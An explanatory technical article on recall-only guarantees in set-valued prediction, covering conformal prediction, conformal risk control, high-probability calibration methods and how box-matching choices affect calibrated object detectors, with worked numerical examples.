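# Recall-only guarantees in set-valued prediction: what they promise, what false positives cost, and how to report both

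## Recall, precision and prediction sets

In set-valued prediction, a machine learning or statistical system answers with several candidates instead of one best guess. The candidates may be possible diagnoses for a patient, classes for a photograph, or boxes around the objects in a camera image. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) defines a set-valued predictor as a function that takes an input and returns a subset of the possible labels. That subset is usually called a prediction set, and the term also covers sets of boxes or pixels.

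A prediction set can leave out true items or include false ones. Many methods with a mathematical proof limit only the omissions. This recall-only guarantee might assure users that the system leaves out at most 5% of the true items on average, but it doesn't limit how many false items the set contains. The 5% is the miss budget, written α, which is the highest miss rate the user allows and is fixed before anyone tunes the system.

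### One street image at two thresholds

An object detector in a car returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "cyclist" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An engineer picks a threshold, and the system keeps only the boxes that score above it. The threshold and the errors that result from it make up the system's operating point.

In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) examined a detector's results on a real street scene from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The detector found five of the nine labelled objects, missed four, and produced no false positives. One of the missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course with the car. The researchers had raised the speeds in the scene to create that collision course.

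Suppose these counts came from a threshold of 0.6 and an engineer lowers it to 0.2. The second row below is invented, but the pattern is typical. The detector finds three more objects and also adds a dozen boxes around shadows and poles.

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5/9 = 55.6% | 5/5 = 100% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 8/9 = 88.9% | 8/20 = 40% |

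A found object is a true positive, a missed one is a false negative, and a box that matches no object is a false positive. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of true items that the system includes. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 44.4% at the higher threshold and 11.1% at the lower one. Precision is the share of included items that are true. It is perfect at the higher threshold, even though the system has missed a cyclist the car is about to hit.

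Engineers who test detectors often count false positives per image instead of precision. For a single image, this is the number of unmatched boxes, which is 0 in the first row of the table and 12 in the second. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard benchmark score for pedestrian detectors, which averages the miss rate at nine levels, from one false positive per hundred images to one per image. The second row is far above that range.

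### Why a recall promise is one-sided

The denominator of recall is the number of true items in the scene, which the system cannot change, so adding a candidate to the prediction set can raise recall but never lower it. The denominator of precision is the size of the set, so a correct addition can raise precision and a wrong one can lower it.

Anyone can therefore meet any recall target by reporting everything, without knowing anything about the problem. Tsibulsky and colleagues call this the degenerate predictor, which returns every label every time, so it always includes the right one but has no practical value. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, describe it as a solution that "achieves perfect coverage but conveys no information".

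Ruling out that one predictor isn't enough. A program that ignores its input, returning the full list 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise, includes the right label exactly 95% of the time and is just as useless. Mahrous and Di Pietro encounter a version of this problem when they first require only that the set be smaller than the full list for some inputs. They find this too weak, because an algorithm can return the full list almost everywhere and still pass. Their stronger condition requires a smaller set on at least a fixed share of inputs. This is still a weak requirement, since a set of 999 labels out of 1,000 counts as smaller.

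Another remedy is to penalize large sets. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, treat recall as including the right class and precision as keeping the set small, and they study scores that balance the two. In a simple score of this kind, a set that contains the right class gets one divided by its size, which is its precision, and any other set gets zero. With ten classes, the full list always scores 0.1, which is also the average score of a random guess.

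A real object detector can't report everything, because it proposes only a limited number of boxes. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) ran YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, on street scenes in different weather and light, and kept every box that scored at least 0.001. Between 11% and 18% of the objects still had no matching box, so no threshold could meet a miss budget below that level. They could meet a 20% budget by setting a separate threshold for each condition, but this produced between 1.6 and 117 false positives per image, depending on the condition. A user who knew only the 20% miss budget could not have known where in that range the false positive count would fall.

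### Coverage, and the cases it counts

Statisticians who work on prediction sets mostly speak of coverage, the probability that the true label is in the set. If X is the input, Y the true label and C(X) the prediction set, the standard promise is

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The best-known way to obtain this guarantee is conformal prediction, a family of methods that set the threshold using calibration data, which are labelled examples not used in training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the guarantee holds for any underlying model, however bad. A poor model produces large sets, possibly infinite ones. A coverage figure alone is therefore no evidence that the model is good, and one has to look at the size of the sets to judge that.

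The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) formally defines a sequence of cases as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Informally, the order of the calibration and test examples carries no information, and the new case resembles the old ones. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, as Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. For example, if someone shuffles a fixed pile of photographs and deals them out one by one, the draws are not independent, since a photograph already dealt cannot come up again, but every order is equally likely. If the calibration photographs all date from July and the new ones from January,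 the order does carry information and the proof no longer applies.

Tibshirani and colleagues also specify that the probability in the formula averages over all the randomness, in both the calibration examples and the new case. This is called marginal coverage. It weights each kind of case by how often it occurs, so rare kinds have little effect on it.

A predictor can have high coverage and still miss every case of a rare class, which matters a great deal when that class is the dangerous one. If 100 of 10,000 camera images show a pedestrian, a predictor that always outputs "no pedestrian" is right on the other 9,900, so its coverage is 99% but its recall for pedestrians is zero.

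If prediction sets omit the true label in at most a share α of all cases, and the class of interest makes up a share π of cases, the miss rate within that class can be as high as α/π. When α is at least as large as π, the sets can miss the whole class. With α at 5%, a class that makes up half the cases can have a miss rate of 10%, and a class that makes up 1% can be missed entirely. Marginal coverage alone would have to be 99.995% to guarantee 95% recall for a class of one case in a thousand.

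The way out is to compute coverage only over the cases of that class. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, did so for a simulated aircraft that steers along the runway by camera. A second network watches the images and flags those likely to lead the aircraft off the runway. The researchers wanted a guarantee on the recall of this monitor, so they calibrated its threshold on dangerous images only. Their proof that this is enough takes a few lines. Recall is the number of true positives divided by the number of positives, so

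recall = P(flagged and dangerous) / P(dangerous) = P(flagged, given dangerous).

The monitor returns a single label, so a dangerous image is flagged exactly when its true label is in the prediction set. Recall therefore equals coverage among the dangerous images, and any bound on that coverage is also a bound on recall.

With many classes the identity holds for each label separately, so coverage among the cases whose true label is y is the recall of y. Tsibulsky and colleagues, who are concerned with missed diagnoses, therefore judge a predictor by its worst label. Average recall can be high even when recall for some labels is low. In *ROD-Dataset*, Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026) tested six small detectors on obstacles that a pedestrian might walk into. Each detector's recall, averaged over 25 classes, was between 0.867 and 0.889. Every detector found all the fire hydrants in the test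 images, but on average they found only about two-thirds of the dustbins.

A coverage guarantee for the dangerous class does not limit how many safe cases are flagged. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a monitor on five runways. Moving the threshold from the usual 0.5 to the calibrated value raised mean recall from 98.0% to 99.2% but lowered accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, from 94.3% to 89.8%. Since recall rose, the drop in accuracy must have come from safe images that the monitor now flagged.

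### From recall to precision

How many of the flags are correct depends on two further numbers. One is the false alarm rate, the share of negative cases that the system wrongly flags. The other is prevalence, the share of all cases that are positive. True positives make up a share recall × prevalence of all cases, and false positives a share false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

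precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)).

Suppose that one case in 1,000 is positive, recall is 95% and the false alarm rate is 2%. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are positive, and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 negative cases. Precision is 95/2,093, or about 4.5%, so there are about 21 false alarms for each correct one. A flagged case is still about 45 times as likely to be positive as a case picked at random.

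Raising recall to 100% at the same false alarm rate would increase precision only to 4.8%. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% at the original recall would increase it to 8.7%, and for half of the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to fall below one in a thousand. Prevalence matters just as much. On a test set in which one case in ten is positive, the same system with the same recall and false alarm rate would have a precision of 84%, so precision measured on data rich in positive cases can greatly overstate precision in the field. The formula also covers the report-everything predictor, whose recall and false alarm rate are both 100% and whose precision therefore equals the prevalence, here 0.1%.

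A recall-only guarantee fixes recall, the first of the three inputs to the formula, and leaves the other two free. In object detection, the false alarm rate is hard to define because nobody can count the places in an image where there is no object, so researchers count false positives per image instead. If an image holds m true objects on average and the detector adds an average of F false positives, precision over many images is recall × m / (recall × m + F), which reproduces the 40% in the second row of the street scene.

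Safety engineers often put recall first because a missed object can lead to a death and, as Taylor and colleagues note, the system gives no sign of the miss while it is running. Writing about a device that warns pedestrians of obstacles, Zandi and colleagues say that "precision governs annoyance, recall governs safety". Putting recall first still needs to be justified. Feifel and colleagues also do so, but add that precision strongly influences how an automated vehicle operates. *SAFERad* (2025) describes driver-assistance developers doing the opposite, giving up some recall to avoid false braking.

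## How calibration guarantees recall

Recall is coverage among the positive cases, so an engineer can guarantee it by calibrating on positive cases alone. The simplest procedure needs n labelled positive cases held out of training and a trained model that gives each case a score, with higher scores for cases that look more dangerous.

### A threshold from ranked scores

The engineer fixes the miss budget α and then takes four steps:

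1. Score the n positive calibration cases.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, which is α(n + 1) rounded down, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score.
4. Flag every new case that scores at or above the threshold.

With 199 positive cases and a budget of 5%, α(n + 1) is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. Nine calibration cases lie below it.

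The proof concerns a single new positive case. Add its score to the 199 calibration scores and assume for now that no two of the 200 are equal. If the cases are exchangeable, every ordering is equally likely, so the new score has a 1 in 200 chance of landing at each rank. The system misses the new case exactly when it scores below the tenth-lowest calibration score. That happens when at most nine calibration scores lie below it, which puts it among the ten lowest of the 200. The chance is 10/200, or 5%. For any n and α,

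P(the system misses a new positive case) = k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Ties can only lower this probability, since the system flags a case that scores exactly at the threshold.

The "+ 1" counts the new case, and leaving it out breaks the guarantee. Allowing 5% of 200 calibration cases to be missed means allowing ten misses, which puts the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score. The chance of missing a new case is then 11/201, or about 5.5%. The correct rule gives k = 10 and a chance just under 5%.

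If α is below 1/(n + 1), k is zero and no calibration score is low enough to serve as the threshold. Even the lowest calibration score leaves a miss probability of 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5% for 199 positive cases. To certify a miss probability of 0.1%, an engineer needs at least 999 positive cases or has to flag everything.

The procedure needs little data when the allowed miss rate is moderate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used this kind of calibration to tune warning systems for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. They ask whether 30 dangerous situations are enough to guarantee a 5% miss rate. Under the rule above they are, because k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 30 scores and the miss probability is 1/31, or 3.2%.

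### Negative cases never enter the calculation

None of the four steps uses a negative case. The positive cases determine the threshold, and the number of false positives then depends on how many negative cases score above it.

If the model's scores were replaced with random ones, the 5% guarantee would still hold, but the system would flag about 95% of all cases, dangerous or not. A model that separates the two classes well might flag 1% of the negative cases under the same guarantee. Luo and colleagues make the same point about their warning systems. Their theorems hold regardless of the score's quality, and in their experiments worse scores raised the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

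To learn the false alarm rate, the engineer has to run the calibrated system on negative cases too. If the engineer then raises the budget α until that rate looks acceptable, α depends on the data, and the proof no longer applies because it requires an α fixed beforehand.

### Several objects in one image

The rank argument treats each case as either found or missed, but a detector may find seven of the ten objects in a camera image. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to losses that can take any value up to a fixed maximum. For a detector, the natural loss is the fraction of an image's true objects that it misses, given some rule for matching boxes to objects. Lᵢ(t) denotes this fraction for image i at threshold t, and equals 0.3 in the example above.

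The selection rule is to take the highest threshold t for which

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 is the loss counted for the new image, assuming the detector misses everything in it. With 199 calibration images and α = 0.1, the calibration losses plus 1 may total at most 20. The calibration losses alone may therefore total at most 19, a mean of 19/199, or about 9.5%. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 10%.

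The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The calibration images and the new image are exchangeable.
- The loss has a known maximum, here 1.
- The loss never rises as the set grows, so lowering the threshold can't make it worse.
- At the lowest threshold, the loss is at most α for every image.

The last of these can fail in practice. The street-scene detector that Taylor and colleagues tested proposed no matching box for some objects.

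The proof starts by supposing that we know the new image's loss at every threshold. Let t* be the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 images is at most α. The selection rule assigns the new image the maximum possible loss, so the threshold it selects is never higher than t*. Since lowering the threshold can't raise the loss, the new image's loss at the selected threshold is no greater than its loss at t*. The value of t* depends only on the n + 1 images as a group, not on which one is new. Under exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any member of the group, so its expected loss at t* is the group's average, which is at most α.

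If each image counts as 0 (found) or 1 (missed), the rule allows at most α(n + 1) − 1 misses in calibration. For n = 199 and α = 0.05 that is nine, so the threshold is again the tenth-lowest score. The smallest usable α is also the same, 1/(n + 1), because a detector that misses nothing in calibration still leaves 1/(n + 1) on the left-hand side.

The rule keeps the expected loss close to the budget α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1) when the images are independent and the loss has no jumps at any fixed threshold. With 199 images and a 10% budget, the expected loss is between 9% and 10%.

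For an image with no objects, the fraction missed is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Recording it as a loss of zero dilutes the mean loss, just as negative cases dilute marginal coverage. Leaving empty images out of calibration avoids this, and the guarantee then covers only images with at least one object.

### Why the loss must not rise

A miss rate can't rise as the set grows, but some other losses can, such as the share of reported boxes that are false. The proof fails for these losses at the step from t* to the selected threshold.

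The failure can be severe. Suppose the loss is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, independently for each image and each threshold. Given enough thresholds, some will by chance show no loss on any calibration image, and the rule will choose one of them. The expected loss on a new image is still 0.9. In their paper on risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum in this way, whatever α the user chose.

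They also give a simple repair, replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any lower one. This restores the guarantee, but the sets become much too large unless the original loss was nearly monotone.

Later work examines how much protection remains without the repair. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that it depends on stability, meaning how little the average loss changes when one example is removed from the calibration data. Monotone losses need no correction for instability, which is why the simple rule works for them. For other losses, the user has to aim below α by a margin that reflects the instability. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, find that when choosing among m thresholds with n calibration examples, the expected loss can exceed α by an amount of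 order √(log m / n). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.15 for 100 thresholds and 199 images, which is more than an entire 10% budget, and about 0.02 for 10,000 images.

### On average or with high probability

Both guarantees so far are averages over the calibration data as well as over the new case. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on images of gut polyps, where the loss is the fraction of polyp pixels missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images to keep the mean loss at or below 10%, measured the loss on 781 others, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The mean loss was 9.87%, within the limit, but the standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, so the loss exceeded 10% in many splits.

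An engineer usually calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. For the rank procedure, we can compute how often that threshold is too high. Let the hard cases be the lowest-scoring 5% of all positive cases in the population sampled. The threshold is too high exactly when fewer than ten of the 199 calibration cases are hard. If the cases are independent draws, the number of hard ones follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 9.95, and the chance of nine or fewer is 46%. So a procedure with a valid 5% guarantee produces a system with a true miss rate above 5% almost half the time.

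In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) found much the same for the common practice of choosing a threshold whose error on the available data is just within the limit. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, only about half of the resulting classifiers kept the true error below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

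Their remedy, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, works with any model that produces scores. The user chooses a second number, δ, the acceptable probability of a bad threshold. The algorithm trains the model on the negative cases and half of the positive ones, then ranks the scores of the remaining positive cases. It sets the threshold at the kth-lowest score, where k is the largest number for which the chance of drawing fewer than k hard cases is at most δ. For 199 held-out cases with α and δ both at 5%, k is 5, because the chance of four or fewer hard cases is 2.7% and the chance of five or fewer is 6.4%. Lowering the threshold from the tenth-lowest score to the fifth-lowest cuts the average miss rate to 2.5%, but the system flags more negative cases. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package, extends the approach to several classes in order of priority, with a separate α and δ for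 each.

The added confidence requires more data. Even k = 1 is too high if the chance of drawing no hard case, (1 − α)ⁿ, exceeds δ. With α and δ both at 5%, the high-confidence guarantee needs at least 59 held-out positive cases, while the guarantee on average needs 19. The 30 dangerous situations of Luo and colleagues are therefore enough for the guarantee on average but too few for the high-confidence one. A system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would catch all 30 with a probability of 21%, so a perfect record on them is only weak evidence that a system's miss rate is below 5%.

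This limit matters when events are rare. Tong and colleagues applied their algorithm to 6,365 records of countries at risk of mass killings, but only 60 of the records were followed by a mass killing. Holding out half of the 60 leaves 30 cases, from which the algorithm can certify a miss rate no lower than 7.4% with 90% confidence.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a high-probability guarantee for fractional losses. At each threshold, the method computes an upper confidence bound that is above the true mean loss with probability at least 1 − δ. The user then selects the highest threshold such that the bound is below α at that threshold and at every lower one. Checking many thresholds does not weaken the guarantee, because the true loss never falls as the threshold rises. If the selected threshold is too high, the bound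 must have failed at the threshold where the true loss equals α, which happens with probability at most δ.

Their simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the mean calibration loss. With 199 images and δ = 0.1, this margin is 7.6 percentage points. To meet a 10% budget, the mean calibration loss can then be at most 2.4%, compared with 9.5% under conformal risk control. The researchers present this bound only as an illustration and recommend tighter ones. For losses of 0 or 1, they recommend the exact binomial calculation, which gives the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm. As a rule of thumb, they suggest around 1,000 calibration points for a 10% budget, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. The guarantee holds with fewer points, but the sets are then larger than necessary.

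Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, dropped the requirement that the loss must not rise. They treat the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. The user lists N candidate thresholds in advance and tests, for each one, the hypothesis that its true loss is above α. Each test gives a p-value, which is small when the calibration data would be surprising under that hypothesis. A threshold passes if its hypothesis is rejected, and a correction for multiple testing limits the chance of any false rejection to δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes therefore has a true loss of at most α. The user may pick any of them, even by reusing the same data, for example to find the one with the fewest false positives. The same tests can also bound precision.

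The choice of correction affects how many calibration cases a threshold can miss and still pass. The Bonferroni method divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, 199 positive cases, and α and δ both at 5%, it allows at most one miss. Fixed sequence testing uses the full δ for each test, starting at the threshold that looks safest and moving towards riskier ones until a test fails. In the same example, it allows four misses, as does the umbrella algorithm. The user must choose the order before looking at the calibration data.

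The table compares the methods for a loss of 0 or 1 and a 5% miss budget. The high-probability methods use δ = 5% and exact binomial calculations.

| Method | The true miss rate is at most 5% | Calibration data | May the loss rise as the set grows? | Fewest positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | on average over calibration sets | exchangeable | no | 19 |
| Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm | with 95% probability | independent, from one source | no (loss of 0 or 1 only) | 59 |
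| Risk-controlling prediction sets | with 95% probability | independent, from one source | no | 59 |
| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | with 95% probability | independent, from one source | yes | 59 |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni over 100 thresholds | with 95% probability | independent, from one source | yes | 149 |

Any of these methods can fail to find a usable threshold. *Risk Control*, the guide to MAPIE, a Python library that implements several of them, warns that calibration can't make up for a model that can't meet the target.

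The right guarantee depends on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues argue that a guarantee that holds on average can satisfy an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may reassure a company with a large fleet less, because failures in different cars could be correlated. They measured little correlation in two real driving data sets, but calibration is another source of it. If every car uses the same threshold, one unlucky calibration set raises the miss rate in all of them. The high-probability guarantee seems better for a fleet operator, or for a regulator who has to approve one particular system, provided there are enough positive cases to support it.

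### The images behind the mean

Both kinds of guarantee limit a mean loss, and very different systems can have the same mean. For example, conformal risk control with α = 0.1 permits an average miss rate of 10%. If every street image contains ten objects, a detector could meet this limit by missing one object in every image, or by finding everything in nine images out of ten and missing all ten objects in the remaining one.

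Averaging by image also gives objects unequal weight. If a detector misses the only pedestrian in one image and finds all 19 in another, the mean loss is 50%, even though it missed only one of the 20 pedestrians. The same problem can arise within an image. Bates and colleagues noticed that a limit on missed polyp pixels could still allow a system to miss a small polyp entirely. If the system finds all 900 pixels of a large polyp and none of the 100 pixels of a small one, it misses only 10% of the pixels. They therefore averaged the missed fraction over polyps, which makes the loss 50% in this example.

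A stricter option is to count an image as a failure if the detector misses any object in it. Bates and colleagues found that this produced larger sets than a limit on the fraction missed, on everyday photographs with several labels each. A middle option is to count an image as a failure only if the detector misses more than, say, a fifth of its objects. This loss is 0 or 1 and can't rise as the set grows, so conformal risk control can guarantee that at most 5% of images fail, though it doesn't limit how many objects the detector misses in those images.

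Tail-risk methods do take that into account. The conditional value-at-risk, a measure familiar from finance, is the mean loss over the worst share q of cases. For the worst tenth of images, it is 10% for the detector that loses one object everywhere and 100% for the one that is sometimes blind. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, brought this measure within reach of conformal risk control through a known formula:

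tail risk = the minimum over c of c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / q.

The user fixes a number c in advance, replaces each loss L with c + max(L − c, 0)/q, and applies the usual selection rule with the new, higher maximum loss. The new loss still can't rise as the set grows. Because the tail risk is a minimum over c, any fixed c gives an upper bound on it. A poor choice of c therefore makes the sets larger than necessary but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing c on separate data.

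Only a fraction of the images now affects the estimate, so the method needs more images. For the worst tenth, the largest possible loss is up to ten times as high as before, and the lowest limit the method can certify with 199 images rises from 0.5% to 5%.

The guarantee of Yeh and colleagues also holds on average over calibration sets. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), combines tail risk with the confidence bounds of risk-controlling prediction sets. In a test on tumour images, the target was to keep the mean miss rate in the worst cases below 20% in at least 80% of calibrations. The method that controls the average exceeded the 20% limit too often to meet this target, while Huang's version met it.

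None of these refinements uses negative cases in calibration. Yeh and colleagues point out that adjusting a finished model to meet a miss budget can produce a high false positive rate. They therefore include calibration in training, so that the model learns to produce as few false positives as it can within the budget.

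## What counts as a found object

Limiting how often a detector misses objects requires a definition of a miss, which the calibration methods take as given. The definition specifies which objects the detector is supposed to find, which predicted box belongs to which object, and how much of an object its box must cover. Changing any of these can greatly change the number and size of the boxes, even if the allowed miss rate stays the same.

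### The labelled objects

Recall counts only the objects that annotators have labelled. A correct box around any other object counts as a false positive. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, found inconsistent labels in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs often used to test detectors. In one picture the annotators had boxed some books individually and others as a block, and in another they had labelled a statue as a person. If the detector reports no person there, that counts as a miss. A very small miss budget doesn't allow for such cases, so calibration has to enlarge the boxes in every image to make up for them.

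The way researchers collect images also affects what the guarantee covers. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, studied the detection of railway signals in 41 videos, about 60 hours of footage, filmed from trains on French lines. To find frames worth labelling, they ran an existing detector over the videos at a low threshold and kept frames in which it reported something. They then labelled every visible signal by hand, which gave 3,508 signals in 3,414 images. This saved a lot of work, but it excluded every frame in which the detector reported nothing. If the detector missed a signal during the train's whole approach, that signal is probably absent from the calibration data, and the guarantee doesn't cover such excluded frames.

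### Matching boxes to objects

Most matching rules use intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a predicted box is the same size as the true one, 100 pixels wide, but sits 40 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 60 pixels of width and together cover 140, so the IoU is 0.43. Andéol and colleagues required an IoU of at least 0.3 in part of their railway study, so this box would count as finding the object. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) required 0.5 in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, which would make the same box a false positive and the object a miss.

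A rule must also specify whether one box can match several objects. If two cyclists ride side by side and the detector draws a single box around both, one cyclist counts as missed under a one-to-one rule. The usual one-to-one rule is the Hungarian algorithm, which chooses the pairs with the best total score. Other rules let several objects share a box, so neither cyclist is missed. Some of the losses in the railway study don't pair boxes with objects. They check only whether the predicted boxes together cover the signal. Andéol and colleagues point out that one box around the whole object and hundreds of pixel-sized boxes are equally good under these losses.

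### Degrees of coverage

Suppose an image shows four signals and the detector returns four boxes. Two signals lie entirely inside a box, and a third is 90% covered. The last box surrounds a platform lamp, so the fourth signal is not covered at all. The table gives the loss for this image under four definitions from the two studies.

| Loss | Requirement | Loss for this image |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based | at least as many boxes as objects, anywhere in the image | 0 |
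| Thresholded | at least 75% of the objects entirely covered | 1 |
| Box-wise | share of objects not entirely covered | 0.5 |
| Pixel-wise | uncovered share of each object's area, averaged over objects | 0.275 |

The count-based loss is zero even though the detector missed a signal, because it counts the box around the lamp instead. Bounding this loss limits how often the detector returns too few boxes, which is a much weaker guarantee than one on recall. The box-wise loss treats the signal that is 90% covered the same as the one the detector missed. That may be right if a second program has to read the signal from inside the box, since the uncovered tenth could contain the lit lamp.

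The pixel-wise loss is more forgiving, but as with the polyp images, a low average can hide an object that the detector missed entirely.

### Sequential Conformal Risk Control

In their 2025 paper, Andéol and colleagues calibrate all of a detector's outputs together. Their method, Sequential Conformal Risk Control (SeqCRC), extends conformal risk control from one adjustable setting to three:

1. The confidence threshold determines which boxes the system keeps.
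2. A margin enlarges every kept box, either by a fixed number of pixels or in proportion to the box's size.
3. A cut-off on the class probabilities determines which labels each box receives, for example "pedestrian or cyclist".

The user fixes a budget for each step before calibration. The threshold is calibrated first, then the margin and the labels in parallel, because both depend on the threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold loss is count-based, and the margin loss is one of the other three in the table. The label loss is the share of objects whose matched box lacks the right label.

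The threshold must also keep enough boxes for the later steps to be able to succeed, because with too few, even the widest margin might not cover enough objects. SeqCRC therefore computes three total losses at each threshold t: the count-based loss, the margin loss at the widest margin and the label loss with every label included. The largest of the three, S(t), must stay within the budget for the first step.

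The method computes two thresholds from S(t):

- The deployed threshold is the highest t for which (S(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.
- The calibration threshold is the highest t for which S(t) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here α is the budget for the first step. With 2,500 calibration images, a budget of 2% and a loss of 0 or 1, the deployed threshold allows 49 images to fail and the calibration threshold allows 50. The calibration threshold is therefore the same or slightly higher, so it keeps the same boxes or slightly fewer. The system uses the calibration threshold only to choose the margin and the labels.

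The proof needs both thresholds because every step reuses the same images. As in ordinary conformal risk control, it uses a hypothetical threshold t*, the one we would choose if we already knew the new image's loss. That loss is between 0 and 1, so t* lies between the two computed thresholds. The proof also uses a hypothetical margin, the ideal one at t* when the new image is included. Both choices treat all n + 1 images alike, so the expected loss on the new image is within budget.

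Both thresholds then err on the safe side. The calibration threshold keeps no more boxes than t* would, so the margin chosen with it is at least as wide as the ideal one. The deployed threshold keeps at least as many boxes as t*, which can only lower the loss. If the deployed threshold were used for both steps, the margin could be narrower than the ideal one, and the proof would fail. Using separate images for each step would also solve the problem, but would leave fewer images for each.

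#### How matching breaks monotonicity

This argument assumes that extra boxes never raise the loss, but matching can violate that assumption. Suppose a box labelled "bus" encloses a whole tram, and lowering the threshold adds a box labelled "tram" around only the tram's front half. A matching rule that gives weight to the class may then pair the tram with the new box. This raises the tram's box-wise loss from 0 to 1, even though the enclosing box is still in the set.

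Andéol and colleagues apply the worst-loss repair from conformal risk control, which makes the boxes larger. The problem with the losses was worst near a threshold of zero, where the detector returns many nearly worthless boxes, so they discarded every box that scored below 0.001 before calibrating. They could also have kept the margin loss from ever rising by matching boxes with a distance that mimics that loss and letting objects share boxes. The label loss could still have risen, because it uses the same matching.

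#### Results on COCO

The researchers calibrated on 2,500 COCO images and tested on another 2,500. They set budgets of 2% for the threshold, 5% for the margin and 5% for the labels. SeqCRC then guarantees that the larger of an image's margin and label losses is at most 10% on average.

With DETR, a widely used detector, the count-based loss in the table kept 26.4 boxes per image. A milder version, which records a loss of 0.2 if the detector returns eight boxes for ten objects, kept 18.9. The same threshold applies to every image, so one low enough for crowded scenes leaves surplus boxes in simple ones, which the method doesn't penalize. In one test image, the method returned a good box around each of two zebras and a third box around both. In another, it returned a box around the moon, labelled as a kite. Both images count as successes under the guarantee.

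Both studies measure box growth using the stretch, the square root of the ratio of the enlarged box's area to the original area. A stretch of 2 means the sides are about twice as long. The next table gives the average stretch for DETR on COCO and for another detector, DiffusionDet, on the railway images. The COCO figures are the best the researchers found for each loss, and the railway figures are for margins of a fixed number of pixels.

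| Loss | DETR on COCO, 5% budget | DiffusionDet on railway signals, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded | 1.63 | 9.83 |
| Box-wise | 1.58 | 3.22 |
| Pixel-wise | 1.06 | 1.56 |

On COCO, covering whole objects requires boxes with about 2.5 times the original area, while the pixel-wise loss requires only about 12% more area. The railway results differ even more. Andéol and colleagues explain that the thresholded loss can force the margin to jump when one more signal has to be covered and the nearest box is far away, and they judged the resulting boxes unusable.

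The matching rule made an even larger difference. Andéol and colleagues compared four rules for DETR on COCO, which has 80 classes, at the same total budget of 10%:

| Rule for choosing an object's box | Average stretch | Average labels per box |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin needed to enclose the object | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest probability for the object's class | 15.24 | 1.04 |
| A mixture of these two | 1.40 | 8.7 |
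| A variant of IoU | 29.15 | 46.8 |

A rule that matches objects to boxes by position alone often pairs an object with a nearby box of the wrong class, and the label set then has to grow until it includes the right one. This is why the pixel-wise stretch of 1.06 came with label sets that included more than half of all classes. A rule that considers only the class can pair an object with a distant box.

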